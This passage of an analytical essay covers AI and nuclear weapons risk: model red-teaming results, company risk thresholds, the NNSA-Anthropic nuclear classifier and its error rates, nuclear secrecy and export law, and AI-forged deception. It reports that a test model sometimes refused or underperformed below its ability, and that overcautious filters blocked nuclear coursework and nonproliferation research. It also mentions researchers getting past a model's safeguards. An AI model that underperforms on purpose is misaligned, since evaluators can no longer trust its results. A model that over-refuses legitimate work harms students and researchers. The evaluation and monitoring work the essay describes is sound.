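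In the equations, AI also speeds up only the side building secret plants. The detectors get the same upgrades on the same dates whether AI stalls or doubles in ability every seven months. Allison and Herzog's reason is that international agencies adopt new technology slowly, and they describe how legal disputes and bureaucracy can leave a promising tool unused for years. But they also report that governments already use AI to search satellite images and trade records. If AI improved as fast as in their most extreme scenario, at least some intelligence agencies looking for secret plants would presumably use it.

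Another difficulty is that the seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of general AI capabilities. Applying it to P assumes that a state's ability to hide a weapons programme grows as fast as a model's ability to do intellectual work. Better AI might well shorten the design stage, but it is much less obvious that it would hide a large plant from satellites. P combines these two effects in a single score, although the skeptical argument depends on separating them.

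Other simplifications make the outlook too optimistic. In the equations, detection never gets worse, but Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed facilities since 2025, which reduces what the world can see without any advance in technology. A programme can also continue after it is discovered, as North Korea's did. On the other hand, a programme that stays secret can still fail to produce a weapon, for all the reasons that Iraq's did.

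Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking and say it does not predict the future. Used that way, it supports a reasonable case for improving detection early, because an upgrade helps little once the evader is far ahead. The figure of 76 per cent deserves much less weight, because it depends on assumptions about speeds, ceilings and imitation. Most of the disagreement with the skeptics is about the ceiling of 120, which Allison and Herzog call a "stylized proxy" for the limits on producing material. A skeptic who thinks fissile material will remain hard to make in secret would choose a lower ceiling.

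## What tests of models have found

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have each arranged for experts to test their models for nuclear risk. The few results they have published are mostly reassuring. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has the classified information that testers need, has published no results.

### Early tests of OpenAI's models

The tests from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's. In January 2023, SIPRI researcher Matt Korda tested whether ChatGPT would help someone make a dirty bomb and found that its safeguards could fail.

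OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later, after having outside experts spend months looking for ways to misuse it. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…*, reported that GPT-4 could produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it to people without expertise, which would shorten their research. The testers thought this was a key source of risk. GPT-4 also gave useful feedback on users' plans to acquire what a weapon requires, and could name the basic components of a dirty bomb. OpenAI said it had reduced such answers in the public version, but that many risks remained.

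Nothing in this list was a nuclear secret. John Burden, who studied AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to getting such weapons. He worried more that GPT-4 could cut the time research takes. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, speaking about biological and chemical weapons, said GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after someone has the material.

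Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, tested GPT-4 for about ten hours, mostly in a version without safety features, to see whether it was much more dangerous than Google. Kahn said the detailed, step-by-step answers seemed "a little bit novel", but "I didn't think it was that scary".

Kahn tested GPT-4 to study how AI might contribute to unintended conflict, though people sometimes cite the results as a verdict on nuclear proliferation. Most of the questions were about disinformation, hacking, and corrupting the data that military systems rely on. Nobody rigorously compared GPT-4 with a search engine. Kahn thought the question would need another look if the technology changed significantly or if someone connected it to other systems, and developers have since done both.

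In 2024 OpenAI had nuclear experts question o1, the model ChatGPT users had in the Los Alamos biology study. The company concluded that o1 could not meaningfully assist in developing nuclear or radiological weapons, but acknowledged that the testers had only unclassified information and that judging some steps of a weapons programme would require the US government's help. The experts could therefore check o1's answers against published physics, but not against the results of actual weapons programmes.

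OpenAI rated o1 as a medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because of its abilities in biology. Someone who saw only the combined rating could easily have assumed that it applied to nuclear weapons too.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The NNSA has the classified knowledge that OpenAI's testers lacked. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the agency began working with the company in April 2024. Anthropic installed a version of Claude on a government system cleared for Top Secret information, the highest of the three main US classification levels. NNSA specialists could then try to get harmful nuclear information out of it (red-teaming) without revealing secrets to Anthropic through their questions. They have since tested later versions.

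Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies in October 2024 to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Axios also noted that AI companies were competing for government contracts. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to cooperate, though it doesn't suggest that the NNSA tested Claude less strictly.

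The results remain secret. According to the news site Firstpost, Anthropic had disclosed no findings from the pilot programme but intended to share results with scientific laboratories and other organisations to encourage independent testing. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it does not publish the NNSA's results and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic therefore may not know which questions produced a worrying answer, or why it was worrying.

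The two organisations' later actions are only weak evidence of what the NNSA found. Anthropic kept releasing new models, so the NNSA probably had not found classified weapon designs in Claude's answers. The NNSA also helped Anthropic build a classifier for nuclear conversations, perhaps because some of Claude's answers were troubling or only as a precaution against later models.

### Amazon's results for nuclear and radiological plans

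In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a far more detailed report, on an experiment with a model that Amazon had not yet released. In the nuclear part, novices with the model did not write materially better smuggling plans than novices with a search engine. The researchers also tested whether the plans were likely to work.

Participants played a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and a budget of $75,000, who wanted to get enough fissile material for one weapon and move it to another country. Two panels of experts estimated each plan's chance of success. For plans made with the model, specialists in nuclear technology estimated an average of 8 per cent, and specialists in terrorism, crime or security estimated 14 per cent. The researchers used the lower figure for comparison with a threshold of 17 per cent, and it was well below it.

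The threshold was based on 23 known cases of theft or illicit transfer of highly dangerous nuclear material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, leaving four possible successes, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 39 per cent. The count also leaves out undetected thefts, which would be the most successful. In all 23 cases someone had already obtained the material, whereas participants in the experiment also had to plan how to get it. The threshold is therefore a very rough guide to what a dangerous plan would look like.

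The results for radiological weapons were more worrying. The scenario involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation.

| | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift over a search engine | Yes | No |
| Plans with expert-level instruction from the model | 68% | 26% |
| Estimated chance of success, lower of the two panels | 23% | 8% |
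| Threshold based on past cases | 7% | 17% |

This difference fits the skeptics' argument about material. Radioactive sources are much easier to get than fissile material, so missing knowledge is a larger part of the obstacle to building a dirty bomb than to building a nuclear weapon. But the two groups had different tasks, budgets and backgrounds, so the comparison can't prove that material explains the difference.

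The 23 per cent also calls for some caution, because nobody carried out any of the plans. Of 42 known radiological plots, 3 led to an attack, and the experts' estimates are more than three times that rate. The plans may have been better than those of real plotters, or the experts may have been too generous. The finding of uplift doesn't depend on this threshold, because it comes from comparing people who had the model with people who did not. Even so, Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as only slightly above the threshold in a table comparing their work with earlier studies.

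Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon gave it extra training aimed at the weaknesses the study had found and updated its content filters. In a second round of tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that the safeguards worked on people like the participants, but weaker evidence that they would stop someone who sets out to get past them.

Gupta and colleagues considered the nuclear question open and recommended, as a medium priority, finding out why the model had helped users reach expert-level plans. They excluded people with medium or high skill from the whole study because companies' safety policies focus mostly on whether a model enables someone who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. That choice is reasonable for a company thinking about terrorism, but it means the study does not cover governments' weapons scientists.

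### How companies rank the risk

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as a single category and rated them from "low" to "critical". In April 2025, OpenAI kept chemical and biological weapons as a tracked category but made "Nuclear and Radiological" a research category (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

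In a tracked category, OpenAI tests every major new model against set thresholds and must have strong safeguards in place before releasing one that reaches the "High" threshold. In a research category, it works on describing the threat and improving tests, and shares summaries with the public where feasible. If a model showed a dangerous nuclear capability, OpenAI would tighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it has not set a threshold that would require this.

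OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about with older tools) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails to meet. It gave the reasons described earlier: classified knowledge, physical barriers and the need for a classified setting.

The physical barriers are a reason to think the risk is small, but the need for a classified setting is only a reason to think it is hard to measure, whatever its size. Low severity was probably not the problem, because OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and planned to prioritize research on them.

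OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and it tests how well they refuse. But these tests don't measure how much a model could tell someone who got around the refusal.

OpenAI's position had barely changed a year later. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework lists CBRN as a single category with three tiers, but OpenAI defines the upper two by what a model could do with chemical or biological threats, so greatly helping a nuclear programme would not by itself place a model in either.

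The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal definition sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A dirty bomb that killed few people but caused several billion dollars in damage to a city would meet only the legal definition. Amazon's results suggest that a model might help a novice most with this kind of attack.

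Anthropic used to have thresholds for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The thresholds in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy cover only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic gives no reason there for leaving out nuclear weapons. The company may think the NNSA's tests make its own unnecessary, or it may agree with OpenAI about the physical barriers. Scale might also be a factor. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people. A single terrorist nuclear bomb would probably kill far fewer, though a nuclear war could kill more.

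Another of Anthropic's thresholds could still cover nuclear weapons. It applies to AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields important to international security, such as weapons development. For now, Anthropic measures only research on AI itself, because it finds that easier to assess and thinks that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other threats. When Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold, it relied on the pace of its own AI research and on whether the model could replace its researchers, both of which provide little evidence about weapons development.

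Gupta and colleagues compared company policies and found that Google DeepMind's and Amazon's thresholds both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind is concerned about models helping people with low to medium resources at any stage from developing a weapon to using it.

| Company | Place of nuclear weapons in its policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research category, with no threshold of its own | Classified knowledge, physical barriers, and the need for a classified setting |
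| Anthropic | Not in the weapons thresholds since the 2026 rewrite | None in the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a threshold for all CBRN weapons | |
| Amazon | Part of a threshold for all CBRN weapons | |

A company may include nuclear weapons in a broad threshold without testing nuclear risks well. It can report that a model is below the threshold without giving a separate nuclear result. A combined rating can also make nuclear risk look higher than the tests showed, as the o1 rating did.

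OpenAI and Anthropic also handle uncertainty about a model's abilities differently depending on the weapon. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached one of its thresholds when it could not rule that out, and Anthropic does the same for known chemical and biological weapons. In biology, this leads to stronger safeguards. Neither company can apply the rule to nuclear weapons, because neither has a nuclear threshold. Uncertainty about the nuclear risk was part of why OpenAI moved it to a category that it watches less closely.

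The best defence of this policy is that a company doesn't need a test to know that a model can't supply plutonium. That is a good reason to worry more about biology than nuclear weapons when considering novices and most terrorist groups, but a weaker one when considering governments that can make their own material. OpenAI's description of nuclear risk includes speeding up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", which sounds a lot like a secret state programme.

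### What a reassuring result shows

If a tester questions a model and gets nothing dangerous, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have refused to share it, or the tester may have asked the wrong questions.

Companies try to rule out refusal by testing versions of their models without safeguards, but this doesn't always work. For much of its biological testing, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 that it had built to help with anything, but found that it still occasionally refused or performed below its ability. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on a test, as a separate area of research. OpenAI also treats any single test as a lower bound on what users might eventually get out of a model, since people keep finding better ways to use one.

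The number of questions matters too. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 questions of a certain kind, a tester who asks 300 of them has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answer, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Finding no dangerous answers in 300 questions is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

But if the rate is 1 in 10,000, the same tester will see nothing dangerous 97 per cent of the time. Someone who automates 10,000 questions would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. They would still have to recognise it among thousands of others, some of them fabricated, which would be difficult for a novice and easier for an expert.

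Results also depend on who tests the model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that three chemistry experts had rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, meaning it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. If Anthropic had asked only the third expert, its published conclusion about chemical weapons would have rested mostly on that person's questions and expectations.

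In Gault's WIRED article, Khlaaf made a more specific objection to the NNSA's tests. If the agency questioned a model that had never been trained on sensitive nuclear data, a clean result would not show that the questions were thorough, because the model would have no such knowledge to reveal however good they were. Khlaaf thought such an inconclusive result was a poor basis for building a classifier.

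This criticism of the questions is sound, but the result could still be correct. If that version of Claude had no dangerous knowledge, it was safe in that respect, however badly the NNSA tested it. However, if the agency uses the same questions on a later model that has learned or worked out more, nobody would know whether they could reveal that model's dangerous knowledge.

The NNSA could check its questions by giving a model classified documents on a closed network and seeing whether its testers could get the contents out. If they failed, their clean results for Claude would mean much less. The NNSA may have done this already, but neither it nor Anthropic has said so.

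In the same article, Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, took the concerns about AI and nuclear weapons seriously but wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it was worried about. Without that detail, nobody can tell whether a test covered the right risk.

The companies and their partners seem to have different dangers in mind. Anthropic says that the NNSA assesses its models for "nuclear proliferation risks", a phrase that could cover almost anything from a student's questions to a state programme. Gupta and colleagues are much more specific, naming the theft and smuggling of fissile material as the main risk. The *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a project of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, gives the example of someone targeting a facility that processes nuclear or radiological material. The project aims to develop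 a shared understanding of the threats and of how to test for them.

A reassuring test result on one of these risks is weak evidence about the others. A model might be useless for planning a theft but still save a government's engineers months of work. None of the published tests measured how much a model would help people with an existing nuclear programme.

### What outsiders cannot check

Because the details of the NNSA's tests of Claude are secret, outsiders don't know what questions the agency asked or how many, whether its testers tried to get past Claude's refusals, or how it decided which answers were dangerous. They also don't know whether it compared Claude with a search engine. Without that comparison, even a worrying answer would be weak evidence that Claude adds to the risk.

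Some of this secrecy is justified. If the NNSA published a question and said that Claude had answered it correctly, it would confirm a fact about nuclear weapons that governments keep secret. Even a model's score on a particular topic might help a weapons builder decide which of its answers to trust, and checking those answers is otherwise one of the hardest problems the builder would face.

Anthropic's policy allows outside reviewers to see nearly complete versions of its risk reports, but their review probably won't help much with nuclear weapons risks. The reports have to cover the threats in the policy, which does not list nuclear weapons separately, and Anthropic can withhold information even from reviewers where the law requires it. Anthropic also can't show reviewers details that the NNSA never gave it.

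Companies' public reports omit details even when the subject is not classified. The developers of STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, applied it to companies' reports and found that none met all its criteria, according to Gupta and colleagues. Amazon's study doesn't name the model it tested, so other researchers can't repeat the work.

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues described their participants, grading scales, thresholds and results without revealing anything dangerous, because they kept the plans private. The NNSA could not safely publish as much detail, but it could probably say which versions of Claude it tested, whether their safeguards were on, what kind of user it had in mind, and whether its findings ever led Anthropic to change or delay a release.

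## Filters and legal limits on nuclear information

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier to spot people seeking Claude's help with nuclear weapons. The NNSA keeps its red-teaming results secret, but Anthropic has published some figures on how well the classifier works.

### Building the classifier

The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but unclassified, so the agency could share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier that works in real time, much like an email spam filter.

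Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so Anthropic tested the classifier on invented conversations. It used examples that the NNSA supplied to generate harmful and harmless test prompts, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

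The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. It labelled the remaining 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described these as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected the error.

Anthropic has since run the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. It caught some of the company's red-teamers, who were deliberately asking Claude worrying questions and did not know the classifier was on. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it also flagged people who were only discussing the news, a kind of mistake that had not shown up in the test.

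### What the figures imply

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but the published percentages are enough to work it out. Let *h* be the share of prompts that were harmful. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that it missed, so

1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962

which gives *h* ≈ 0.73. With 300 prompts, that means about 220 harmful ones and 80 harmless ones.

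At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is compatible with any false-positive rate up to about 3.7 per cent, or 37,000 false flags per million harmless conversations. At that rate, the classifier would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 80 without a mistake, because (1 − 0.037)^80 ≈ 0.05. The true rate could be far lower, but to show that it was below 1 in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false flags.

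The million conversations here would resemble the test prompts, which were presumably about nuclear subjects. Requests to Claude on unrelated subjects, such as recipes, would hardly ever trigger the classifier.

The detection rate is less uncertain because it was measured on a larger number of prompts. The test included about 220 harmful ones, so the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably between 91 and 97 per cent. A bigger doubt is whether real conversations resemble invented ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its test prompts were clear examples and that real users' conversations were "more complex and surprising". If it also measured the final figures on prompts it had already used to adjust the classifier, they would somewhat overstate the classifier's performance.

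### Why rare misuse makes false flags matter

Very few people who ask about nuclear subjects are trying to build a weapon, so a filter that wrongly flags even a small share of the others can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. This figure is invented, since nobody outside the companies knows the real one. Suppose also that the false-positive rate is 3.7 per cent, the highest rate consistent with the test results, and that a second review clears 99 per cent of the false flags but keeps 95 per cent of the true ones.

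| Out of a million nuclear conversations | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 999,900 | 100 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 37,000 | 95 |
| Still flagged after a second review | 370 | 90 |

After the first stage, about one flag in 390 is real. Staff who had to read hundreds of innocent conversations to find each real case would probably stop reading carefully. After the second stage, about one flag in five is real, and a small team could review those flags. If the false-positive rate were 0.1 per cent instead, about one flag in twelve would be real even without the second stage.

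Anthropic's second review, which it calls hierarchical summarisation, examines several flagged conversations together. In the Middle East case, it correctly identified the conversations as being about current events. A question that looks odd alone may look ordinary beside the user's other questions about the same news story. But a second review can only remove flags, so in this example it cannot catch the five harmful conversations that the classifier missed, and it wrongly clears five more.

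Running the classifier on only part of the traffic lowers the detection rate further. If Anthropic checked a tenth of conversations, it would catch about 9.5 per cent of the harmful ones. But a weapons project lasts years, and someone who relied on Claude throughout would have many conversations with it. If each had an independent 9.5 per cent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 50 conversations would be over 99 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier that misses one of a person's conversations may miss similar ones for the same reason. Even so, the monitoring is more useful against a long project than against a single question.

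Companies catch real users this way in other fields. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

### Preparation or security theatre

Gault reported Khlaaf's objection that Anthropic's promise is "both a magic trick and security theater". A company that announces a defence against its own product also advertises the product, because people will assume that a model that needs a nuclear filter knows something about building nuclear weapons. If Claude has no such knowledge, Anthropic gets credit for blocking help that Claude could not have given.

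The impression could do some harm. Officials might spend time on chatbots that they could have spent guarding uranium, and a group that had dismissed a nuclear project as hopeless might reconsider.

Anthropic argues that models are improving and that monitoring should be ready before they become dangerous. This seems right, if incomplete. The classifier took more than a year of red-teaming and joint work to build, which is longer than companies now take to replace their best models. If the NNSA had waited until a model gave a dangerous answer, people could have used that model for months before anyone had a filter. A classifier also gives the company some idea of how many people are asking for dangerous nuclear information, which is worth knowing even if Claude's answers are useless to them.

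The two positions are partly compatible. Building a classifier as a precaution is sensible, but presenting it as proof that the model is already dangerous is misleading. Khlaaf's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the publicity than to the classifier. It would be stronger still if the filter placed a heavy burden on the government or on the people it blocks.

Critics of the partnership worry that the government is handing sensitive information to private companies that face little regulation. The NNSA seems to have been careful in this project, keeping the classified material and sharing only the list of indicators and some example prompts. But the list has some value to a weapons builder because it shows which subjects the government considers most worrying. Anthropic also plans to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and each additional company that has the indicators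 could leak them.

When filters block legitimate requests, they mostly affect students, engineers and researchers. Anthropic gives the example of an overcautious system that refuses to help with nuclear engineering coursework. Stewart observed in 2024 that language models often would not help nonproliferation researchers analyse a text about a specific proliferation problem, so a filter meant to slow the spread of weapons also hindered people working to prevent it. Stewart suggested giving some groups carefully controlled access to an unfiltered model. This would help people at established institutions, but probably not students or journalists.

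The harm from a false flag depends on what it triggers. If the flag blocks an answer, it immediately wastes the user's time, but if it only sends the conversation for review, the user loses some privacy, usually without knowing it.

### A voluntary filter

No law required Anthropic to build the classifier, and other companies can decide whether to copy it. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily copy it.

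Open-weight models are harder to filter. Their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. As Stewart pointed out, even if the developer supplied a classifier too, users could run the model without it. The developer would also never see their conversations, so it could not review them or close an account.

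Open-weight models limit what any company's filter can achieve. If one is as helpful as Claude on some question, blocking Claude's answer mainly inconveniences honest people. A filter protects most when the filtered model is much more capable than any model people can download, and that protection lasts only until downloadable models catch up. A government that wants a lasting limit on nuclear information therefore has to consider the law.

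### Born secret

American law has treated nuclear information as a special case since 1946. *Security Classification of Information* describes how Congress used the Atomic Energy Act of that year to continue the Manhattan Project's strict secrecy and to create a category called Restricted Data. This category covers information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and on the production of fissile material, except what the government has declassified. A second Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1954, is still the basis of the system.

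Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret". The government has used this power over private work, but rarely. It classified a company's laser method for enriching uranium under the Atomic Energy Act, and the head of the Department of Energy's classification office knew of at least one other case, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists.

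If information created in a private laboratory can be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists, the same is presumably true of information in a chatbot's answer. Zhang and Henderson describe what might follow under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it a crime to communicate or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law. If the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that a model was disclosing nuclear secrets, they could subpoena its developer to examine its answers.

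Zhang and Henderson doubt that lack of intent would be enough to protect a developer, though it looks like the best defence, since no AI company wants its model to help an enemy of the United States. In the Progressive case, the judge seemed to infer from the information's potential for harm that the publisher had reason to believe it would do harm. A court could treat AI companies the same way, especially those that have warned in public that their models might soon pose CBRN risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. Unfortunately, the companies that spoke most openly about the danger would then have the weakest defence.

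The rule could apply differently to models with published weights. If a company runs its own model and can filter the output, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. But if someone can retrieve nuclear secrets from weights that anyone can download, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves, or at least the part that holds the secrets, might be born secret. The developer could not recall the weights after release, and an American court could do little about a developer in another country.

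No court appears to have applied the Atomic Energy Act to a language model, and the Progressive case is a weak precedent because the court issued only a temporary order. An AI company would argue that the First Amendment protects at least some of its model's answers. It would also object that it cannot reliably withhold secrets that nobody is allowed to tell it. The NNSA's indicators partly solve this problem for the companies that have them.

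The same uncertainty affects independent researchers. A researcher who gets a correct, detailed answer about weapon design while testing a model may have received Restricted Data without authorization. The requirement of intent would probably protect an honest tester from prosecution, but the risk gives researchers a reason to avoid the subject. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models, so that smaller companies have a proper process instead of depending on private conversations with officials. They give priority to open-weight models and AI systems that can do scientific research on their own.

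They also wonder whether controlling information is the right approach. They suggest that if models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets become available to the average person, governments might do better to intervene later in the process. For nuclear weapons, the obvious thing to control is fissile material, which governments can still count and guard after the information has spread.

### Export controls

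Restricted Data is a fairly narrow category. A separate set of American rules, Part 810 of the federal regulations, covers unclassified nuclear technology and help with foreign nuclear activities. The Secretary of Energy can approve certain countries in advance (Morgan Lewis, *DOE Officially Welcomes Singapore and the Philippines to the Generally Authorized Club*, 2025). American companies can now export some technology and assistance to 51 destinations without asking first, but they must report it (NNSA, *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand*, 2026). For other destinations they generally need specific permission.

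These rules cover technical assistance as well as documents and equipment. Stewart warned in 2024 that a company might breach export controls if its language model gave foreign nationals such assistance with weapons or dual-use technology. An engineer would need permission to advise a foreign enrichment plant by email, and it isn't obvious why a company should be free to sell the same advice through a chatbot.

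The Department of Energy rewrote Part 810 in 2015, and Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy* notes that the new version exempts information in the public domain. A model that repeats a textbook is therefore probably outside the rules. The exemption fits less well when a model works out something unpublished or solves a problem the user describes. The 2015 version also covers exports to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a company can't comply just by checking which country a user is in.

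Rules about nationality are hard to apply to a chatbot. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which runs a different system of export controls, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) links the order to reports that researchers had got past the models' safeguards and reached their full hacking abilities. Nuclear weapons were not the reason for the order. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

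The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. Four days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer, which ended the episode after 18 days.

The law firm Mayer Brown considers the order's legal basis novel because the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and because it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which it seemed to assume it already had. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. According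 to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

Critics of the order also questioned how much uplift the models provided. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They thought that taking the models away would hurt defenders more than attackers, who had other tools. The same question would arise if the government restricted a model over nuclear risks, but it would be harder to answer in public because most of the evidence would be classified.

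The government can therefore get a commercial model withdrawn within days if it is alarmed enough, however the courts might later rule. Federal agencies can also take the milder step of examining the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, if the companies agree. President Trump signed the executive order allowing these reviews ten days before the Anthropic order.

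### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53, the first American state law of its kind, mentions nuclear weapons directly. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, a "catastrophic risk" includes a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The main requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, with others to follow, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

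The law mostly requires disclosure and does not ban models that give such help. According to MultiState (2025), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

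This gives companies wide discretion over nuclear weapons, and OpenAI, for example, left them out of its upper CBRN tiers. The phrase "expert-level assistance" is also ambiguous, because it compares the model with an expert rather than a search engine. A strict reader of the law might apply it to the smuggling plans in Amazon's study that reached expert level. A company could reply that a model does not "materially contribute" if it adds nothing to what a search engine provides.

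SB 53 also faces political opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and California had the most to lose, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would suspend such laws for three years. The privacy group EPIC has opposed both moves and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The dispute was unresolved at the end of November 2026.

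States may also lack the power to regulate the risks of nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Atomic Energy Act may already give the federal government sole authority over them. They were writing about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from CBRN weapons. The argument seems weaker against SB 53, because asking a company to publish its safety policy does not control who may know a nuclear secret.

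The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers who follow the code must always consider four risks. One is the risk of CBRN attacks and accidents, which includes a model making such attacks easier for people with hostile aims.

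Another of the four risks in the European code is harmful manipulation, which includes using AI to deceive people who make high-stakes decisions. A forged report of a missile launch could fall under this category, even though it would contain no Restricted Data and would not count as help with creating or releasing a weapon under SB 53.

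## Deceiving those who decide on nuclear use

Someone who wants a nuclear war doesn't have to build a weapon, because nine governments already have thousands between them. Deceiving one of those governments at a bad moment might be enough. In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) argues that provoking a war is fast becoming a more accessible alternative to getting a nuclear weapon or making a dirty bomb.

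Most of the skeptical argument doesn't apply to this kind of attack. The first premise is irrelevant here because a person who invents a missile launch needs no secret knowledge of how warheads work. The second premise, that models fabricate, describes something a forger wants them to do. A model that can invent a director's quotation for a nonexistent fuel plant can also invent one for an accident or an ultimatum. The forger also doesn't need fissile material or people who can work with it, since the victims already have both.

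Mistakes also matter less in deception than in building a weapon, where a single error can spoil the result. A false story can contain several obvious errors and still work if someone involved in the decision believes it for an hour.

Secrecy becomes a barrier again as a forgery gets closer to official channels. Anyone can imitate a news story, but military orders carry authentication codes, which a model can't work out from published text. The fourth premise, that models add little to what people could already do, also remains. People forged letters and spread rumours of war long before computers, so anyone who claims that language models create a new danger has to show what they add.

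### Catalytic war

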